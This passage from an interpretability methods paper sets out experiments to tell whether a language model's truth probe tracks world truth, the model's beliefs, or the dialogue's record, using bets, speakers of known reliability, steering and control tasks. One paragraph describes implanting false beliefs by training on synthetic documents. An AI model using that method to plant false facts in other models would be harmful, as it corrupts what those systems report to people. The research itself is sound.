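An experimenter can decide what the model believes by asking it the question several times in fresh chats, where nobody has asserted anything, and keeping the propositions on which it answers consistently. This is the easiest alternative to using the probe's own score, which would be circular.

This establishes what the model believed before the dialogue, but its view may have changed since. Even a model's own reasoning can change it. In one experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, two models reasoned about a case several times and gave several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

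A researcher should therefore measure belief at the point in the dialogue where the probe is read. They can copy the conversation up to that point, test the belief in one copy and read the probe in another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly ask for beliefs and actions in separate contexts, so that one doesn't affect the other.

A direct question inside the dialogue might just get the answer on record. A bet is better, because its outcome depends on the facts and not on what the speakers agreed. If a bet gains k points when the proposition is true and loses one point when it is false, it is worth taking when

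P(true) > 1 / (k + 1)

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses k = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that takes the bets at k = 9 and 19 but refuses those at k = 2 and 4 is acting as if the probability were between 10% and 20%. For stronger beliefs, the researcher can offer the same bets on the opposite claim.

Weaker models in that study often required a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet, so it helps to vary the framing. The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) do this with matched amounts. For example, staking 100 to win 400 and paying a premium of 100 for an insurance payout of 500 are both worthwhile in expectation when the event's probability is above 20%.

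*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* fits one number per case, the inferred belief, to sixteen responses. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined. For weak models it did much worse. Many of the models that researchers have probed are small, so one stated probability is unlikely to be enough to infer what they believe.

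Yamin and colleagues describe two checks on a model's stated belief. First, if the stated belief contains everything relevant that the model knows, also learning the model's choice shouldn't improve predictions of the truth. Second, the model's choices should shift steadily as its stated probability rises. Both checks are necessary, because a model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would pass the first. In medical diagnosis tasks, models' choices contained information that their stated beliefs left out, though only a little in the strongest models.

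Researchers can also set B directly by training a model on documents that treat a false fact as true. This changes the model's belief without anyone asserting anything in the dialogue. In their strictest probing test, Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts alongside the false ones, and the same precaution makes sense here, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

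The usual method needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses showing belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts. This method has a drawback for separating belief from the record, because the tag puts the claim in the context and may change R along with B.

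Their scoring rule is still useful. A response counts as showing belief only if the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. Acting on a claim while attributing it to the prompt is closer to Stalnaker's acceptance than to belief. In one comparison, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

Mistakes about B distort the other weights. Suppose that in a fifth of the (1,1,0) cases above, the model had stopped believing the proposition. Those cases belong with (1,0,0) and score 0.3, so the rest must average 0.425 for the overall average to be the observed 0.4. The corrected weights are b = 0.125 and r = 0.475.

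### Errors that the model believes

Researchers can test whether the probe tracks truth or the model's beliefs by using questions the model gets wrong. They ask trivia questions in fresh chats and keep the wrong answers that the model repeats and bets on. They then run the probe on two statements, one giving the model's answer and the other the correct answer, with no conversation before either.

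| What the probe reads | Statement with the higher score |
|---|---|
| World truth | the right answer |
| Belief | the model's answer |
| Record | neither, unless speakers would presume one of them |

There are plenty of suitable errors. In Tran's set of 500 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 230 wrong and still got them wrong when the user asked again. The same was true of 160 questions for Llama-3-8B and 139 for Mistral-7B. Starting a fresh chat corrected at most 5% of these errors.

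Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the researcher has to compare right and wrong answers that the model would bet on equally. Otherwise a belief probe would score the right answers higher and appear to track world truth. Tran's probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, but Tran didn't match the answers this way. If the scores still differed after matching, that would mean the activations contain correct information that the model's choices don't use.

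### Who said it, and who agreed

The remaining designs need claims on which the model has no prior opinion. Zheng and colleagues' scenarios provide these, each with three objects of the same kind, such as the gates of an office complex, and a property that someone can check by looking. The gates don't exist, so world truth can't explain a change in the reading, and the gates that nobody mentions serve as a comparison. The predictions below are inferences from the theory, except where a study is named.

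When a listener agrees with a claim, the agreement is normally evidence for the claim as well as uptake of it, since people tend to agree with what they think is true. To remove the evidence, the researcher can tell the model that a randomly drawn card decides how the listener replies. The user and the assistant also get their information from the same sensor log, which is right nine times in ten, so a report is equally strong evidence whichever of them makes it.

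| Who says "The side gate is closed" | Listener's reply | Model's belief | Assistant's commitment | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | accepts it | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| User | asks how the user knows | 0.9 | no | no |
| User | changes the subject | 0.9 | only if silence counts as assent | only if silence counts as assent |
| Assistant | accepts it | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Assistant | asks how the assistant knows | 0.9 | yes | no |
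| Assistant | changes the subject | 0.9 | yes | only if silence counts as assent |

A belief probe should return the same score in all six rows. When the listener asks for a reason, the score from a probe of the assistant's commitments should depend on who the speaker is, while the score from a probe of common ground should not. The rows in which the listener changes the subject also test competing accounts of common ground. Farkas and Bruce treat confirmation as the default, so on their account the claim would usually become common ground in those rows.

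The researcher should add a few unrelated turns before reading the probe, so that the result can't simply reflect who spoke last. Lampinen and colleagues didn't rule out that explanation for their dialogue in which two sides argue about consciousness. Repeating the dialogue with the other side speaking last would test it.

Nobody has run the full design. Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger studied what happens when a partner asserts something, and Tran varied the user's reply to a model's answer. But Tran's users could have known the answers, so their replies were also evidence about whether the model was correct.

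### Withdrawing a claim

People usually withdraw a claim because they learn that it is wrong, which changes the belief and the record together. But they can also withdraw it for reasons unrelated to its truth. The assistant might say that it isn't authorised to report on gates and take back its statement, although the sensor log is as reliable as before. Conversely, a second, more reliable log might contradict the assistant before it has had a chance to respond.

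| What happens after the assistant's claim | Belief | Assistant's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | stays | stays |
| The assistant withdraws it for lack of authority | stays | ends |
| A better log contradicts it, and the assistant hasn't responded | falls | stays |
| The assistant withdraws it because it misread the log | falls | ends |

The two middle rows matter most because belief and commitment respond to them in opposite ways. The model might still take the talk of authority as a hint that something is wrong with the claim, so the researcher should check that the model's bets haven't changed.

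Existing studies come closest to the last row. In Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' test, the remark that cancels an implied claim also gives a reason to doubt it. When Gemma's assistant criticized its earlier statements about chakras, it also gave a reason to doubt them. Under Robinson and colleagues' rules, retracting an opening claim ends the dialogue, so an experiment on retraction would have to drop that rule.

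### Supposing and reading aloud

A speaker can say a sentence without claiming that it is true. In one version of this design, the user says "suppose the side gate is closed", works out what would follow and then returns to the facts. In another, the user reads "the side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, as in Zheng and colleagues' classroom. The dialogue should make clear that someone filled in the worksheet at random, so the sentence is no evidence about the gate.

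| Use of "The side gate is closed" | Belief | Speaker's commitment | Accepted in the conversation | Words present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asserts it and the assistant goes along | rises | yes | yes | yes |
| The user supposes it, while the supposition lasts | unchanged | no | yes | yes |
| The user has dropped the supposition | unchanged | no | no | yes |
| The user reads it from the worksheet | unchanged | no | no | yes |

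If a probe reading rises during the supposition and falls back afterwards, that would point to Stalnaker's acceptance. A list of commitments should instead gain the conditional the speakers worked out ("if the side gate is closed, deliveries must use the front") and keep it after they drop the supposition. Reading aloud mainly tests for probes that respond to wording, because only the last column predicts a lasting rise in that case.

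Zheng and colleagues have run the reading-aloud comparison on models' answers, and Lampinen and colleagues tested a related case using stories and a probe. Nobody seems to have recorded a truth probe's output before, during and after a supposition.

### Evidence without assertion, and assertion without evidence

According to the testimony objection, a reading may rise after an assertion because the model sensibly believes the speaker. To answer this objection, a researcher needs to vary the evidence separately from the assertion. The researcher can give the model evidence in a sensor reading that the user doesn't see and nobody mentions, or present assertions from speakers whose reliability the model knows.

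Suppose the gate is equally likely to be open or closed, and a speaker says it is closed. If she reports its state correctly nine times in ten, her statement multiplies the odds that it is closed by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If she tosses a coin to decide what to say, the factor is 1. If she says the opposite of the truth nine times in ten, the factor is 1/9.

| What the model learns | Belief that the gate is closed | Speaker's commitment |
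|---|---|---|
| A private sensor, right nine times in ten, shows "closed" | 0.90 | none |
| A reliable speaker says it is closed | 0.90 | yes |
| A speaker who tosses a coin says it is closed | 0.50 | yes |
| A speaker who is usually wrong says it is closed | 0.10 | yes |

The speaker who is usually wrong gives the clearest test, because his claim should lower the model's belief while adding to his commitments. If the reading rises and the model's bets on "closed" fall, persuasion can't explain the rise. If the bets rise too, the claim has raised the model's belief when it should have lowered it, and the result is ambiguous again.

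These predictions concern the speaker's commitments, not common ground. On the mentalist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim enters the common ground only if the hearer trusts the speaker, so a distrusted speaker's claim would stay out. On Stalnaker's account, the assistant could still add that claim by agreeing to proceed as if it were true.

This works only if the model can discount what a speaker says. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tested a version of this skill with witnesses who call each other liars. Models such as GPT-4o generally did better with an odd number of arguments, where the right answer was "yes", than with an even number, where it was "no". In one response, a model accepted Alice's statement that the train was late, although Bob had said she was lying, on the grounds that there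 was no evidence she was. Those models are old, but a researcher should still check whether the model being studied can discount a speaker before interpreting the probe.

No study seems to have combined a truth probe with bets and speakers of known reliability. Schouten and colleagues came closest by using prompts that labeled premises as incorrect, but they did not have a speaker with a track record vouch for those premises.

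### Steering the record

To test whether a model uses a record of the dialogue, a researcher first needs a candidate direction to steer. The speaker who tosses a coin provides a way to find one, because his words are no evidence whether he asserts them or reads them aloud:

d_R = mean(asserted and accepted) − mean(same words read aloud)

The private sensor similarly gives a candidate belief direction, since nobody has said anything:

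d_B = mean(sensor shows "closed") − mean(sensor shows "open")

The researcher adds each direction to the activations at the claim and continues the conversation in separate copies. In one copy, the user asks the assistant, "If the side gate turned out to be open, would you have to correct anything you've told me?" In another, the model is offered a bet on whether the gate is open.

| Direction added | What the assistant says it is bound by | What the model bets on |
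|---|---|---|
| Record | changes | stays |
| Belief | stays | changes |
| A general tendency to say "yes" | changes | changes |
| A random direction of the same length | stays | stays |

If the record direction changed only the answers about obligations and the belief direction changed only the bets, that would be strong evidence for two separate states. If the record direction changed both, the model might be using its record as evidence about the gate, or d_R might partly encode belief.

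If the answers about obligations didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model can still access its earlier statements in the transcript. One remedy is to replace the activations at every token of the claim and the reply with those from a parallel dialogue in which the assistant only read the sentence aloud. If the model still reports the original commitment, it probably isn't relying on those activations.

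Nobody has run this pair of tests. Schouten and colleagues came closest when they steered premises, which changed the probe's average reading on a conclusion by at most about ten percentage points, but they didn't test the model's choices.

### Controls

A probe can also learn its labels without finding anything general in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets one of 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word goes with which label. They then computed

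selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with only ten hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the full network are almost equally accurate, but the network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Dropout, a common precaution that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, didn't fix this. A dialogue study would give each proposition a random label and keep that label in every conversation. A probe that learned the random labels nearly as well as the propositions' real status would have too much capacity to be informative.

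Holding out propositions is the other defence against memorising, and it made several of Tran's results disappear. The researcher should also hold out ways of agreeing, because if every accepted claim in training is followed by "Yes, that's right", a probe for common ground may only have learned to detect "yes". The wording-only check from *How High Is 0.6?* would show how well a probe could do from such phrases alone.

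A withdrawal always comes after the claim, so a probe for retraction could be detecting only position in the transcript. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's idea to control for position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the study's main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A dialogue study could likewise shuffle the labels "standing" and "withdrawn" among activations from the same turn.

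Shuffling the labels also shows which changes a meaningless probe would produce. Tran refitted the probe 100 times on shuffled labels and measured how much its score rose for errors that the model kept. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was 0.38 for the real probe and near 0 for the shuffled ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled probes matched or exceeded the real probe's rise.

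Stating a sentence makes it more predictable later, and a probe might respond to that predictability. The researcher can compute the sentence's likelihood in each condition and add it to the sum as a fourth term. A question such as "Is the side gate closed?" is another useful control, since it repeats most of the words without committing anyone to an answer.

Each design also needs a version with irrelevant text of the same length. When Schouten and colleagues trained probes without premises, irrelevant text often changed the probes' output about as much as a relevant premise did.

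Finally, Adarsh and colleagues found that the truth direction itself can rotate when context is added, so the researcher should compare the original probe with ones retrained inside dialogues. The original probe shows what the existing truth direction follows. If a probe retrained on record labels succeeds, the activations contain a record somewhere, but the original probe would not necessarily have been reading it. The training dialogues should include all eight combinations in equal numbers, or the retrained probe will have the same ambiguity as the original.

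### What would refute each reading

The pure world-truth reading is the easiest to refute. It fails if the score for a fixed proposition changes reliably with the conversation, by more than irrelevant text would change it, or if the model's confident errors score higher than the right answers. The reversals in long conversations already count against it.

The pure-belief interpretation is wrong if the measured value rises after a claim from the speaker who is usually wrong, while the model's bets on that claim fall. It is also wrong if the value drops when the assistant withdraws a claim because it lacks the authority to make it, but the model's bets don't change.

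The pure-record reading is wrong if the private sensor changes the probe's score before anyone has mentioned the gate. If the score stayed the same whether the speakers accepted, challenged or withdrew a claim, it would not be tracking common ground, though it could still be tracking a bare list of past assertions. If reading the sentence aloud raised the score as much as asserting it, the probe would probably be responding to the words, and none of the three readings would explain the rise.

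A probe that mixes the three could fail all of these tests, in which case the result to report is the weight of each. Measuring small weights takes many propositions. If scores within a combination have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two averages of n propositions has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/n). With 32 propositions in each combination, that is 0.05, so a weight of 0.1 would be only two standard errors from zero. With 128, the standard error is 0.025. Running more dialogues about the same few gates wouldn't help much, because their scores aren't independent.
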